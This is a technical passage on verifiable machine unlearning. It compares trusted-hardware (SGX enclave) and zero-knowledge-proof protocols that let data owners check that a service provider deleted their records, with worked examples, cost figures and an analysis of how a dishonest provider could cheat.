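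Target model correctness concerns the service before the deletion. The prediction $p$ must come from the model with the published hash, and that model must come from training on the owner's data:

$$M_1 \leftarrow F(M_0, D), \qquad p \leftarrow G(M_1, t).$$

This prevents the provider from presenting a decoy that never learned from the record and then "deleting" the record from it.

Unlearning correctness concerns the deletion itself. Write $[m_u]$ for the part of the model that the record affected, which is A2 and A3 in the SISA example. The provider must discard that part and retrain it on the remaining data:

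$$M_2 \leftarrow F(M_1 \setminus [m_u],\; D \setminus d_u).$$

New model correctness requires the prediction $p'$ for the new test input to come from the model whose hash the provider published after the deletion. The proof that accompanies an answer must therefore show that $G$ was run on that model. If the provider goes back to $M_1$, the hash won't match. A single test verifies the source of only one answer, and no owner will check every answer, so Weng and colleagues add an automated auditor that runs in an enclave and monitors later predictions.

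These properties are less formal than the security game. Weng and colleagues write them as statements that must be true, without defining an attacker or an extractor. They argue that the owner can verify these properties, but they assume that the enclave works as intended and its programs have no bugs.

### Which cheating does each definition cover?

A provider running a simple service can cheat when it trains the model, deletes a record, adds data from other users, or answers queries.

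| Moment | Dishonest act | Eisenhofer and colleagues | Weng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train | present a model that did not come from the agreed training | covered by the proof of training | covered by target model correctness |
| Delete | skip or alter the agreed deletion | covered by the proof of unlearning | covered by unlearning correctness |
| Add data | put the deleted record back | covered by the next proof of training | no rule for adding data |
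| Predict | answer from the old model | left out | covered by new model correctness |

The gap in the third row arises because the definition does not distinguish putting the record back from honestly adding somebody else's data. If the provider served customers from either resulting model, the owner would notice that its hash differed from that of $M_2$, but could not tell from the hash which change the provider had made. Weng and colleagues say their design extends to several deletions, provided that people choose what to delete without regard to the models they have seen. Someone who asks for deletion because of an answer the model gave them would break that condition.

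Eisenhofer and colleagues agree that users need to know that the provider answers from the latest model, but they treat this as a separate problem for which others have already proposed solutions. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) likewise treats proof of unlearning as one step in a longer verifiable process. Combining the two definitions seems straightforward in principle. Every answer would carry a proof that it came from the model in the most recent commitment, and everyone would have to see the same sequence of commitments. Eisenhofer and colleagues assume this last condition by modeling all users as one party.

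### What both definitions assume

Proving deletion requires a way to tell records apart. Two users might upload the same photo, and a deletion request from one of them should not remove the other's copy. Eisenhofer and colleagues have the provider attach a unique identifier to each record, and assume that users can prove who they are, so that a stranger can't delete their data. Weng and colleagues assume that the training data doesn't overlap, and when there are several data owners, they include the owner's identity in each record's fingerprint. A valid proof therefore covers one record under one identifier. An identical photo under another identifier can stay in the training set, and a provider could exploit this by re-entering a deleted record under a false name.

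Both also need the agreed procedure to be public and suitable, but neither provides a way to check that it is. Weng and colleagues further assume that the data owner is honest, and they do not consider copies of the data or the model that the provider keeps elsewhere.

Neither definition protects the deleted record from someone who has access to the model both before and after the deletion. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* points out that an attacker can sometimes use the two versions together to infer or reconstruct what the provider removed. Even an honest deletion with valid proofs could therefore expose the record.

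## How does trusted hardware attest to a deletion?

Weng and colleagues put their definition into practice by running SISA training inside an Intel SGX enclave. They chose hardware over zero-knowledge proofs because the proofs required too many computing resources. A SNARK system of the time needed 86 GB of memory to prove a single multiplication of two 512-by-512 matrices. But the widely used version of SGX leaves applications only about 94 MB of protected memory, and one fifth of the training data in their experiment takes up 133 MB. The training data and the saved submodels therefore have to stay in the provider's ordinary storage, where the provider can alter them. Most of the design is meant to ensure that the enclave detects any such changes.

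### What stays inside and what goes outside

The enclave keeps two small structures in its own memory. One is a filter, a compact table for checking whether a record belongs to the training set. For each record, the enclave encrypts the data together with an identifier and the enclave's own identity, then cuts the result down to a fingerprint of 8 or 12 bits. Each fingerprint $f$ of a record $e$ can go in either of two places:

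$$h_1 = \mathrm{Hash}(e), \qquad h_2 = h_1 \oplus \mathrm{Hash}(f),$$

where $\oplus$ compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 where they differ. If both places are full, the enclave moves an older fingerprint to its alternative place, which it can work out without fetching the record. To look up a record, it checks both places for a matching fingerprint. Computer scientists call this a cuckoo filter, and unlike the better-known Bloom filter, it supports deletion.

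The other structure is the key list, which has one entry per record. Each entry contains the record's identifier, a tag (1 for present, 0 for deleted), a pointer to the record outside the enclave, a pointer to a submodel, and a random number called a seed. Only the last record in each slice needs the submodel pointer and the seed, because SISA saves one submodel per slice.

The provider stores each record outside the enclave with a message authentication code, a short value that nobody can compute without a secret key. If the provider changes the record, the code no longer matches. The enclave also computes an integrity code for each submodel by hashing the submodel with its seed.

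### Training and the three signatures

In the twelve-record example from earlier, shard A holds records 1 to 6 in three slices of two, and training produces the submodels A1, A2 and A3.

The provider starts an enclave containing four public programs, which maintain the key list, fill the filter, train the model and make predictions. The enclave has a signing key that never leaves it, and anyone can look up the matching verification key. The data owner uploads the six records. The enclave adds each one to the filter and the key list, moves the records to ordinary storage outside the enclave, and signs the filter $c$.

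The enclave then trains the model slice by slice. It fetches records 1 and 2, checks them against their codes and the filter, and trains A1. It draws a seed, computes the hash $H(\text{A1} \,\|\, \text{seed})$, where $\|$ means joining the two, and writes A1 to outside storage with this hash. To train A2, it reloads A1 and recomputes the hash with the seed it kept. If the hashes differ, it halts. Otherwise it continues training on records 1 to 4, and repeats the process for A3. At the end it signs the filter together with $h$, the hash of A3 and its seed.

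When the owner sends a test input $t$, the enclave reloads A3, checks it against $h$, computes a prediction $p$ and signs that too. The owner now has three signatures:

$$\sigma_d = \mathrm{Sign}(c,\ \text{filter and key-list programs}),$$
$$\sigma_m = \mathrm{Sign}(c,\ h,\ \text{training program}),$$
$$\sigma_p = \mathrm{Sign}(p,\ t,\ h,\ \text{prediction program}).$$

The first two share the filter $c$, which ties the training run to the owner's data, and the last two share the hash $h$, which ties the answer to the model from that run. A provider that answered from another model could not produce a $\sigma_p$ containing the right $h$.

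The owner checks the same three signatures regardless of the number of slices, because the enclave checks A1 before training A2, and A2 before training A3. Without these checks, the owner would have to verify a signature for every submodel in the chain.

### Following record 3 through a deletion

Suppose the owner now asks the provider to delete record 3. The enclave removes the record's fingerprint from the filter, sets its tag to 0 and removes the pointer to the data. It also discards A2 and A3 and erases their seeds, but keeps A1. It then signs the new filter, $c'$.

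Next it reloads A1, checks it, and retrains A2 and A3 without record 3, giving each a new seed.

| Record | Key-list entry before | Key-list entry after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | tag 1 | unchanged |
| 2 | tag 1, linked to A1 and its seed | unchanged |
| 3 | tag 1 | tag 0, no link to any data |
| 4 | tag 1, linked to A2 and its seed | tag 1, linked to the new A2 and a new seed |
| 5 | tag 1 | unchanged |
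| 6 | tag 1, linked to A3 and its seed | tag 1, linked to the new A3 and a new seed |

The enclave signs $c'$ together with $h'$, the hash of the new A3 and its seed. The owner sends a new test input and gets back a prediction, signed together with a model hash. The owner then checks that record 3 is missing from $c'$, that the training signature covers $c'$, and that the prediction signature covers $h'$. If all three checks pass, the prediction came from a model that the enclave retrained without record 3.

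The seeds protect against a provider that saves copies of the old A2 and A3 before the deletion. The enclave produced both submodels, and each has a genuine integrity code. If that code were an ordinary hash of the submodel, the provider could put the old A3 back in storage with its old code, and the enclave would accept the pair. Instead, the enclave hashes the submodel it finds in storage together with the newest seed, so the old A3 fails the check. The provider cannot compute a matching code because it does not know the seed. Swapping A1 for a submodel from another shard fails for the same reason.

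As a side effect, $h'$ would differ from $h$ even if retraining produced exactly the same model. A new hash by itself is therefore not evidence of retraining, so the owner has to rely on the training signature.

To avoid retraining after every request, Weng and colleagues suggest collecting requests and then retraining from the earliest affected slice, since regulators often allow time to comply (a month in the UK). If requests for records 3 and 5 arrive in the same month, the enclave retrains A2 and A3 once each, whereas handling the requests separately would require retraining A3 twice. When several people contribute data, they upload in turn, and each checks the enclave's signature on the current filter before adding their records.

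### False matches in the filter

Different records can share a fingerprint, since 12 bits allow only 4,096 different fingerprints. Weng and colleagues give a false-positive rate of about 0.003 for their filter, so about three of every 1,000 correctly deleted records would still appear to be in the training set. This happens when a remaining record has the same fingerprint in one of the same places.

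The enclave resolves this with the key list, where the tag 0 on record 3 shows that the record was deleted, whatever the filter indicates. Because of the tag, the enclave also doesn't have to insert and look up every record again when it retrains a slice.

The owner is in a weaker position because, in the protocol's listing, the signature $\sigma_d$ covers the filter and the programs but not the contents of the key list. An owner whose deleted record still seems to be in the filter has to trust that the attested program set the tag correctly. Adding a hash of the key list to the signed message and showing the owner the relevant entry would probably fix this with little overhead.

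The provider could also run two copies of the enclave and send the deletion request to only one of them. Weng and colleagues include the enclave's identity in each fingerprint to prevent this, but they describe the identity as a hash of the enclave's contents at launch, so two copies of the same program would seem to share it. This is less of a problem for an owner who compares hashes than for customers who don't know which hash is current, because the copy that kept record 3 would sign its answers with the old $h$.

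### The auditing enclave

A second enclave on the provider's machine acts as an auditor, so that the owner doesn't have to check every answer. The two enclaves exchange keys and open a secure channel. Whenever the first enclave handles a query, the auditor reads the input and output, contacts Intel's verification server to check the attestation, and logs the result. If a check fails, the auditor issues a report with its own attestation. The owner only has to verify these reports, and a regulator can do the same without seeing anyone's training data.

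This is a sensible way to save the owner work, but the auditor observes only the calls that reach the enclave. If the provider ran a copy of the old model outside the enclave and used it to answer most customers, the auditor could not check those answers. They would have no valid signature, so customers could expose the fraud, but only if they expected signatures and complained when they were missing.

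The provider can also switch the auditor off. Weng and colleagues leave such denial-of-service attacks out of scope. An owner should probably treat a gap in the log as a failed audit, which requires someone to know how many queries the log should contain.

### What the experiment measured

Weng and colleagues tested the design on Purchase, a dataset of shopping records with 280,367 training examples and 31,152 test examples. They split the training set into 5 shards of about 56,000 records each. The model was a small network with two fully connected layers, 600 inputs and two output classes. They trained only one shard in the enclave, reasoning that the others would work the same way. The reported accuracy of 95.14% is therefore for a single shard's model, and the experiment did not test the step that combines the shards' predictions.

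Reaching 95.14% accuracy took 22 epochs with minibatches of 1,000 records, and required careful tuning because the enclave's memory was limited. Neither deleting one record nor varying the number of slices from 1 to 12 clearly affected accuracy.

The filter took 192 KB and the key list 2.85 MB, adding about 3 MB of storage in total. SISA would have needed the other 135 MB of records and submodels anyway. The extra storage is small, but it grows with the number of records. At about 54 bytes per record, the two structures would fill 94 MB at around 1.7 million records, leaving the enclave no room to train.

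The experiment also compared the filter with a Merkle tree, the standard structure for this job. A Merkle tree hashes each record, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one hash, the root, remains. Checking a record means recomputing the hashes on the path from that record to the root, about 16 for a shard of this size.

| Operation on one record | Filter | Merkle tree |
|---|---|---|
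| Insert | 0.034 µs | 6.3 µs |
| Look up | 0.035 µs | 12.6 µs |
| Delete | 0.037 µs | 12.6 µs |

The filter was between 185 and 360 times faster than the Merkle tree, but those timings are for 8-bit fingerprints, which raise its false-positive rate from 0.003 to 0.041, while the tree makes practically no false matches. The absolute time saved is also modest, since looking up every record in the shard once would take about 2 milliseconds with the filter and 0.7 seconds with the tree.

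The paper gives learning and unlearning times only for SGX, with no comparison to the same training outside the enclave. As expected with SISA, deletions from earlier slices take longer. Saving and reloading submodels takes negligible time compared with training. "Minimal overhead" is one of the paper's stated goals, but the results omit the largest part of the overhead, the slowdown from running in an enclave at all.

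### What the signatures cover

If the hardware works as intended, the signatures establish that a particular program trained a particular model on the records in a particular filter, and that this model gave a particular answer. An SGX attestation, or quote, contains the program's measurement, the program's own message, the identity of whoever signed the program, and whether debugging is switched on (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, *Laminator*, 2024). The hardware attests to which program started, but everything about the deletion is in the program's message, so it is only as reliable as the program.

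The protocol therefore depends on bug-free programs. A bug could be an honest mistake in the training code, but it could also let the provider take control of the program after launch by feeding it malformed data. The quote would still look normal, because the initial memory was correct. Attacks that redirect a running program this way are outside the paper's scope.

*EXIA* (Huang, Kao and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial remedy. A more privileged component inside the trusted environment hashes every input that reaches the program, in order, and the verifier compares the result with the inputs they expected. An attack that begins with an unexpected input then shows up as a mismatch. In tests, this added between 0.44% and 5.89% to the training time of two small image networks, and 0.47% for a 124-million-parameter version of the language model GPT-2. However, the verifier must know all the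 inputs. That is realistic for a public dataset or a single owner who uploaded everything, but not for a service trained on thousands of people's private photos. Even a single owner might struggle with the SISA protocol, because the enclave also reloads submodels that the owner has never seen.

*VerifiableFL* (2024) raises a related problem for federated learning, in which several parties train a model together while each keeps its own data. An attestation made at deployment would not reveal that a participant later skipped a step meant to remove personal information from the data.

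Weng and colleagues' remaining assumptions are that nobody can forge the enclave's signatures or find collisions in the hash functions, that the provider can't tamper with the enclave's memory, and that the signing key and the seeds stay secret. Eisenhofer and colleagues contrast this reliance on hardware with their own protocol, which depends on cryptography alone.

The protocol must keep its seeds and signing key secret from the provider, but not the training data or the model, which the provider already has. A side-channel attack, which infers secrets from signals such as timing or memory access, is therefore harmless to the proof if it reveals only a training record. If it reveals a seed, the provider can compute a valid integrity code for an old submodel and restore it. If it reveals the signing key, the provider can sign anything, and the owner's checks become worthless. Researchers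 had already extracted secret keys from SGX by 2022, and Weng and colleagues leave defense against such attacks to other countermeasures.

### Later designs

Few later designs use trusted hardware specifically for deletion. Duddu and colleagues generalize two of the signatures: an SGX enclave signs statements that link a dataset and training settings to a model, or an input and a model to an output. Their system runs ordinary Python programs, whereas Weng and colleagues had to rewrite their network in C++. Duddu and colleagues did not build their system for unlearning, so a provider would still need something like the key list to prove which records it removed between one model and the next.

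*Towards Verifiable Federated Unlearning* (2025) includes hardware attestation among several ways to verify deletion in federated learning. An enclave would carry out the unlearning and combine the participants' updates. The paper presents a framework for future systems and doesn't specify a protocol in as much detail as the one above.

*Trustworthy and Controllable Professional Knowledge Utilization in Large Language Models with TEE-GPU Execution* (Cai, An and colleagues, 2025) describes a more concrete alternative that avoids retraining. Each organisation contributes specialist knowledge to a language model by training an adapter, a small set of extra parameters that adjusts the model's behaviour. It trains the adapter on its own machines and loads it into its own enclave. The main model never changes. It runs on ordinary graphics processors and continually gets the adapter's corrections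 from the enclave.

To withdraw, the contributor sends the enclave a signed request. The enclave overwrites the adapter with zeros and returns a final attestation containing a revocation marker. If the marker doesn't arrive, the contributor should assume the erasure failed. In tests with GPT-2 Large and Llama-3.2-1B, answering a query took 7.3 to 14.4 seconds. It took 68.0 to 89.0 seconds when the whole model ran in the trusted environment, and 4.9 to 7.3 seconds with no protection.

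This is much simpler than retraining, but removing a contributor's whole adapter is an easier problem than removing one record from parameters that everyone's data has shaped. To remove a single record, the contributor would have to train a new adapter. The attestation also covers only the enclave's copy. Each correction is a linear function of the values the main model sends to the enclave, so a provider that recorded enough of these values and the corrections could in principle reconstruct the adapter and keep using it, unless the enclave limited or disguised the corrections it returned.

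## How does a zero-knowledge proof show a deletion?

A provider without trusted hardware needs evidence that depends on cryptography alone. Eisenhofer and colleagues built a protocol for this from a SNARK and a collision-resistant hash function. The hashes record which data the provider has trained on and which it has deleted, and the SNARK proves that each change to these records came with the correct change to the model. The protocol meets their security definition for any training and deletion procedure that fits the three agreed functions $f_I$, $f_T$ and $f_U$.

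### Four hashes and three circuits

At the end of every iteration, the provider publishes a commitment of four hashes, one each for the model, the state (whatever the agreed functions need to store), the training list and the deleted list. The two lists have separate hash chains. Each entry in a chain is the hash of one record's user identifier, features and label.

The provider then has to prove that the new commitment follows correctly from the old one. It does this with a circuit, a program that is written as constraints and returns true or false. Each kind of iteration has its own circuit.

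| Circuit | Private inputs | Conditions for returning true |
|---|---|---|
| Initialisation | starting state and model | both match their hashes, and both lists are empty |
| Training | old state, deleted list, new records | the deleted list matches its hash and has not changed; no new record is on it; appending the new records gives the new training chain; running $f_T$ gives the new state and model |
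| Unlearning | old state, training list, records to delete | the training list matches its hash; removing the records gives the new training chain; appending them gives the new deleted chain; running $f_U$ gives the new state and model |

The hashes are public inputs, so a user who kept the previous commitment can check that the new proof starts where the last one ended.

The training circuit reads the whole deleted list but only appends to the training chain, and the unlearning circuit does the reverse. Appending requires only the old chain value and the new entries, so neither circuit has to compare two complete lists. The unlearning circuit still hashes the entire training list twice, before and after the deletion. Deleting one record from a million would take about two million hashes, whichever deletion rule the service used.

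As printed, the initialisation circuit checks that the provider knows a state and a model with the published hashes, but it doesn't run $f_I$. With retraining, the state contains the training data, so a provider could start with some records already in the state while both lists were empty. Every later retraining would include those records, and they would never appear on a list. The paper's text treats $f_I$ as part of what the provider proves, so this is probably an omission from the listing. The circuit is also easy to fix, because $f_I$ and its settings are public and any user can compute the correct starting hashes.

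### Why being on the deleted list shows absence

A hash chain makes it easy to prove that a record is on a list, but not that a record is missing from it. To prove directly to a user that their record is absent from the training list, the provider would have to give them the hash of every record on that list. The protocol instead proves that the user's record is on the deleted list and that the deleted and training lists share no records.

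The second part follows from the circuits, one iteration at a time. Both lists start empty, so they share no records. A training iteration leaves the deleted list alone and adds only records that are not on it. An unlearning iteration removes from the training list everything that it adds to the deleted list. If the lists were separate before an iteration, they are separate after it, and so for every $i$

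$$D_i \cap U_i = \varnothing, \qquad (u,d)\in U_i \;\Rightarrow\; (u,d)\notin D_i.$$

The user's own proof is a path in the deleted chain. The path consists of the chain value just before their record and the hashes of any entries after it. Without the SNARK proofs, the path would show only that the provider had added the record to a list.

The unlearning circuit doesn't check that the record was on the training list beforehand. If it was there, the circuit removes it, and the deleted list grows either way. The path shows that the record is absent now, but not that the provider ever trained on it in that form. A user who wants to know whether the provider did could ask for a path in the training chain when they first upload the record.

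### Four records and an attempt to cheat

This example reuses the one-parameter model, whose parameter starts at 0 and moves halfway towards each record. Four users contribute the records 4, 8, 2 and 6, and the user who contributed 8 later asks for its deletion. Let $h_8$ be the hash of that record, and similarly for the others, and let $c_0$ be the value of an empty chain. The provider deletes the record by retraining.

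| Iteration | Event | Model | Training chain | Deleted chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | initialise | 0 | $c_0$ | $c_0$ |
| 1 | train on 4, 8, 2, 6 | 4.75 | $H(H(H(H(c_0,h_4),h_8),h_2),h_6)$ | $c_0$ |
| 2 | delete 8 | 4 | $H(H(H(c_0,h_4),h_2),h_6)$ | $H(c_0,h_8)$ |

The user whose record is 8 receives a path containing only $c_0$, because no other record was deleted. They compute $H(c_0,h_8)$ and find that it matches the commitment.

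Suppose the provider tries to train on the deleted 8 again. This would move the parameter from 4 to 6, and the provider needs a valid proof of training for that step. The training circuit takes the deleted list as a private input. If the provider enters the true list, the 8 appears both there and among the new records, so the circuit returns false. If the provider enters an empty list, it hashes to $c_0$ instead of the required $H(c_0,h_8)$. A different list with the required hash would be a collision, which nobody can find in practice.

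The provider can't shorten the deleted list by publishing $c_0$ as its new hash, because the training circuit requires the new hash to equal the old one. It can't shorten the list during an unlearning iteration either, because the unlearning circuit only appends. If the provider trains on the 8 without declaring it as an input, the training circuit runs $f_T$ with no new records and gets 4, whose hash doesn't match the published hash of 6.

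The general security proof uses the same reasoning. Suppose a provider wins the security game, so that every proof passes although a record deleted at iteration $k$ is back in the training set at iteration $\ell$. Because the SNARK is sound, an extractor can recover the datasets behind the proofs. Because the hash function is collision-resistant, the provider cannot know two different lists with the same hash. The user's path shows that the record is on the deleted list at $k$. Records are never removed from that list, so the record is still on it at $\ell$. But the deleted list and the training set have no records in common at $\ell$, so the record cannot be in the training set, which contradicts the assumption. The provider could therefore win only by breaking the SNARK or the hash function.

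Eisenhofer and colleagues point out that an enclave could evaluate the same circuits and sign the result instead of generating a SNARK. This would be useful for the hardware protocol of Weng and colleagues, which has no rule for adding data. The provider would get the protection against deleted records being added back without the computation needed to generate a SNARK.

### What the proofs cost

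Proving takes a lot of computation even for very small models. Eisenhofer and colleagues trained a linear regression model (a weighted sum of the inputs) on 100 synthetic records with 10 features each. They trained it for three epochs, updating the model after each record. They generated the proofs with Spartan, a proof system that needs no trusted setup, on a server with 256 GB of memory.

The proof of training had about 8 million constraints. It took 4 minutes 32 seconds to produce and 1 minute 36 seconds to verify, and the choice of deletion rule made almost no difference to either time. Ten of the 100 records were then deleted under each of the three rules.

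| Proof of unlearning | Retraining | Amnesiac | Optimisation-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraints | 8,102,288 | 616,005 | 919,456 |
| Time to prove | 4 min 58 s | 2 min 18 s | 53 s |
| Time to verify | 1 min 48 s | 49 s | 20 s |

Producing or checking a non-membership path took less than a second.

Three epochs over 100 records make 300 updates, so the proof of training cost

$$\frac{272\ \text{seconds}}{3\times 100\ \text{updates}} \approx 0.9\ \text{seconds per update},$$

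or about 27,000 constraints. The update itself needs only about twenty multiplications, ten to make the prediction and ten to adjust the weights. Most of the remaining constraints probably come from rounding fixed-precision numbers after each multiplication, with some for hashing the records.

Deletion by retraining took slightly longer to prove than the original training, even though it covered 90 records instead of 100, probably because the unlearning circuit also has to hash the old training data before removing anything. In all these runs, the deleted list was empty beforehand. In a service that had been running for years, the training proof would also have to hash the earlier deletions and compare them with the new records.

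Of the two approximate rules, amnesiac unlearning has a third fewer constraints than optimisation-based unlearning, yet its proof takes 2.6 times as long. Subtracting the stored steps is trivial, but the circuit must first check that they are the steps the provider took during training. In an earlier version of the paper, Eisenhofer and colleagues call this a hidden cost. The stored steps are part of the state, and the public commitment contains only the state's hash, so the circuit has to hash all of them. With ten weights, 100 records and three epochs, that is about 3,000 numbers.

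The circuit for the optimisation-based rule computes 30 new updates, three for each of the ten deleted records, and has no stored steps to check. Each update takes 27,000 constraints, so the updates account for about 0.8 million of the circuit's 0.92 million constraints.

The number of constraints is a poor measure of the prover's work here because some constraints are much longer than others. In *Spartan*, Setty counts the non-zero entries in the matrices $A$, $B$ and $C$, which is the total number of terms in the equations. The prover's work grows in proportion to this count. The amnesiac circuit has 12.2 million non-zero entries, about 20 per constraint, while the optimisation-based circuit has 7.7 million, about 8 per constraint. Hash functions designed for proof systems tend to produce long equations because they mix their inputs by adding many values together, which adds terms but needs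 no extra constraints. The larger number of entries explains why the amnesiac proof is slower, but perhaps not the whole gap, since 1.6 times as many entries took 2.6 times as long.

The amnesiac proof currently has to process the whole training history even if only one user leaves. Storing the steps in a Merkle tree would probably help, since the circuit could then check only the 30 steps it subtracts instead of all 300.

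Proofs take longer for more complex models. Logistic regression, which adds a sigmoid to the weighted sum, took 5 minutes 8 seconds to prove on the same amount of data. Neural networks with only a few dozen weights took longer still. One with two hidden neurons took 9 minutes 50 seconds, and one with four took 24 minutes 16 seconds and required 42 million constraints.

The earlier version of the paper also gives times for proofs of linear regression training on seven small public datasets. The quickest proof took 2 minutes 22 seconds for 100 credit records, and the slowest took 13 minutes 36 seconds for 554 records. Each of these two datasets had six features. If the proofs cover only the 80% of records used for training, as seems likely from the constraint counts, both took about 0.6 seconds per update. Proving time therefore seems to grow in proportion to the number of updates, at least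 over this small range.

Before proving anything, the provider must also compile the program into constraints. Compilation took between 17 seconds for optimisation-based unlearning and 48 minutes 45 seconds for retraining, almost ten times as long as the retraining proof.

### Checking takes longer than training

In this experiment, verifying the proof took a minute and a half, while an ordinary computer can perform 300 updates of a ten-weight model in a tiny fraction of a second. The proof lets users check the training without seeing anyone's data, but checking it takes far more work than repeating the computation, although people often describe SNARKs as a way to avoid that work.

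Verification was slow because Eisenhofer and colleagues chose the variant of Spartan in which the verifier reads every equation. In the other variant, the verifier processes the circuit once, keeps a short commitment to it, and can then check each proof in under a second. Setty explains that anyone can do this preparation because it involves no secret values. For the proof of training, the preparation took a little over 8 minutes, and the faster checks would make up for that by the sixth proof. However, this variant raised the provider's proving time from four and a half minutes to about 34, which could still be worthwhile if thousands of users check each proof. The preparation is also only valid for one circuit, and a circuit for 100 records can't be used for 101.

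The proofs are small. According to the software library's documentation, docs.rs' *Spartan*, a proof for about a million constraints takes 48 KB in the variant used here and 142 KB in the other. The same page warns that the library has had no security review or audit. A service that relied on it would need one, since a bug in the verifier could invalidate the security proof's guarantees.

### Masking records instead of removing them

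*zkUnlearner* keeps the circuit unchanged. Wang and colleagues fix the dataset and use a mask with one bit per record, where 0 marks a deleted record. To delete data, the provider changes the mask and retrains from scratch. The user privately tells the provider which of their records to remove. The provider then publishes a commitment to that user's part of the mask, and the user checks and signs it. For users who request no deletions, this part is all ones.

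To remove whole records, the circuit multiplies each record's contribution to the gradient by its bit. For a linear model with predictions $p_i$, correct answers $y_i$ and features $x_{i,j}$, the gradient for weight $j$ is, up to a constant factor,

$$\nabla_j = \frac{1}{\hat N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} b_i\,(p_i-y_i)\,x_{i,j}, \qquad \hat N=\sum_{i=1}^{N} b_i.$$

Suppose a model has a single weight of 10 and trains on two records. The first has the input 2 and the answer 14. The model predicts 20, so the error is 6 and the record contributes $6\cdot 2=12$ to the sum. The second has the input 1 and the answer 8, so it contributes $2\cdot 1=2$. The gradient is the average, 7. If the first record's bit is 0, the sum is 2 and $\hat N$ is 1, so the gradient is 2, as if the provider had trained on the second record alone. Dividing by the original number of records would have given 1, and the deleted record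 would still have slowed the training. The formula needs an extra rule for batches in which every record is masked, because $\hat N$ would be zero.

The AND rule described earlier makes deletion permanent. For single bits, AND is the same as multiplication:

$$b^{\text{new}} = b^{\text{old}}\cdot b^{\text{requested}}.$$

This takes one constraint per bit. The circuit also has to ensure that every mask value is 0 or 1, for instance with $b\,(1-b)=0$, because a value of 2 would count a record twice.

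The mask can also cover individual features instead of whole records. With one bit for every feature of every record, a user could remove the pixels that show their face and leave the rest of the photo in the training set. The circuit multiplies each feature by its bit, so a deleted feature becomes zero, which isn't quite the same as missing data. In a photo, zero may mean black, and the model then trains on a picture with a black patch. The label and the remaining features also continue to influence the model, so a user who wants no influence would need to ask for the whole record to be deleted.

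For class labels, Wang and colleagues use exclusive-or (XOR), which flips a label's bit wherever the mask contains a 1. If the code for "dog" is 1, 0, 0 and the code for "fox" is 0, 1, 0, the mask 1, 1, 0 changes the label from "dog" to "fox". This is more a way to correct wrong or outdated labels than to delete anything. It is also reversible, because applying the same mask again changes the label back to "dog".

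### What the mask adds to the cost

Wang and colleagues compared the number of constraints with and without the mask. The mask added about 1.6% for a linear regression model with four features, and 0.17% for a small neural network with four inputs, four hidden neurons and four output labels. These percentages are low partly because most of the constraints compute commitments, which require far more constraints than the mask's few multiplications. Still, a provider that already proves its training could add the mask with few extra constraints.

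On a desktop-class processor with 16 GB of memory, proving a single training step on 50 records took 0.37 seconds for linear regression and 0.94 seconds for the neural network. The test used Groth16, a proof system with very short proofs. Each proof was 192 bytes long and took 0.2 seconds to verify.

The 0.37 seconds comes to about 7 milliseconds per record, against 0.9 seconds in the earlier experiment. The difference comes from the setup, not the mask. The models had four features instead of ten, the weights changed once per 50 records instead of after every record, and the proof system was different. A full training run also takes many steps, and according to Wang and colleagues, Groth16's proving work grows in proportion to the number of steps. One pass through 50,000 records would take a thousand steps, or about 16 minutes for this tiny network, if the machine had enough memory for a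 circuit a thousand times as large.

Masked records still take up space in the fixed circuit, so they add computation to every later proof. If half the users left, retraining would take about half as much ordinary computation, but proving it would take as long as before.

### How fair are the criticisms of the earlier protocol?

Wang and colleagues say the mask solves six weaknesses in Eisenhofer and colleagues' construction. Some of these weaknesses are real, but Wang and colleagues also misdescribe the earlier work.

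Eisenhofer and colleagues used stochastic gradient descent with a batch size of 1, and their protocol accepts any deterministic training function. Wang and colleagues' clearest mistake is to write that this earlier protocol works only with full-batch gradient descent, in which every update uses the entire dataset. They also give this as a reason for not comparing running times. Their criticism that the earlier protocol has no defence against forging is stronger, and it is why *zkUnlearner* has the provider choose its minibatches with publicly verifiable randomness.

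They also object that every deletion changes the circuit, and that each new circuit needs a new trusted setup. The first objection is reasonable, because a retraining circuit for 90 records differs from one for 100, and 48 minutes is a long time to spend compiling for each batch of requests. A provider could reduce this recompilation by fixing the sizes in advance and padding the lists with dummy records, but the published protocol doesn't include that.

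The system that Eisenhofer and colleagues built uses Spartan, which needs no trusted setup. It would need one with Groth16, which they mention as an alternative. *zkUnlearner*'s experiment also needs a trusted setup, which took 8.9 seconds for the single training step. Setty notes that the secret values behind the public parameters of such a setup must stay secret, or the proofs are no longer sound. A provider that ran the setup itself and kept those values could forge proofs of deletion, so somebody independent has to run it. *zkUnlearner*'s mask would also work with Spartan, and that combination seems the most attractive because users could prepare the fixed circuit once and then check every later proof quickly.

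The provider issues the non-membership path immediately after the deletion, when the user's record is in the newest batch at the end of the deleted list. The path contains one chain value and the hashes of later records in the same batch, however many records were deleted in earlier years. At 32 bytes per hash, even a batch of 10,000 deletions would give a path of at most about 320 KB. Wang and colleagues argue that the path grows with the deleted list until it is prohibitively long, which would be true if the record were near the start of the list. The list's length matters more in the training circuit, which has to hash the whole list for every proof.

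The earlier protocol keeps the deleted records and their positions in the training data private, since the provider publishes only the hash of the deleted list. Wang and colleagues say that it publicly moves the records' hashes to that list, and so reveals their number and positions. They are right about the number, because the size of the circuit shows how many records the provider deleted in that iteration. Each path also gives its user the hashes of other records from the same batch, and someone could identify such a record if there are few enough possibilities to try. *zkUnlearner* hides both the number and the positions, since a mask with one 0 looks the same from outside as a mask with a thousand 0s.

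Finally, the earlier protocol deletes only whole records. A user can partly get around this by having the provider delete a photo and then uploading a copy with the face blacked out. The copy has a different hash, so the training circuit accepts it. This takes two proofs instead of the one required with the mask, and the user has to prepare the copy. But it also works for a service that keeps collecting new data, which *zkUnlearner* doesn't allow.

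## What can a dishonest provider still do with a valid proof?

A valid proof of unlearning shows that the provider ran the agreed deletion program on the data it committed to. The provider can still keep the record it was supposed to remove, or much of what the model learned from it, because the program may leave the provider some choices and the proof covers only what the program does.

### Choosing the minibatches

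A zero-knowledge proof rules out the simplest forgery, in which the provider keeps the old model and falsifies the training log by substituting other minibatches. This forgery relies on the auditor tolerating small rounding differences. A circuit always rounds the same way, so the substitute minibatches must produce exactly the committed parameters or the proof fails. Coarse rounding could restore some tolerance, however, because with 16 binary digits after the point, two values less than about 0.000015 apart may round to the same number.

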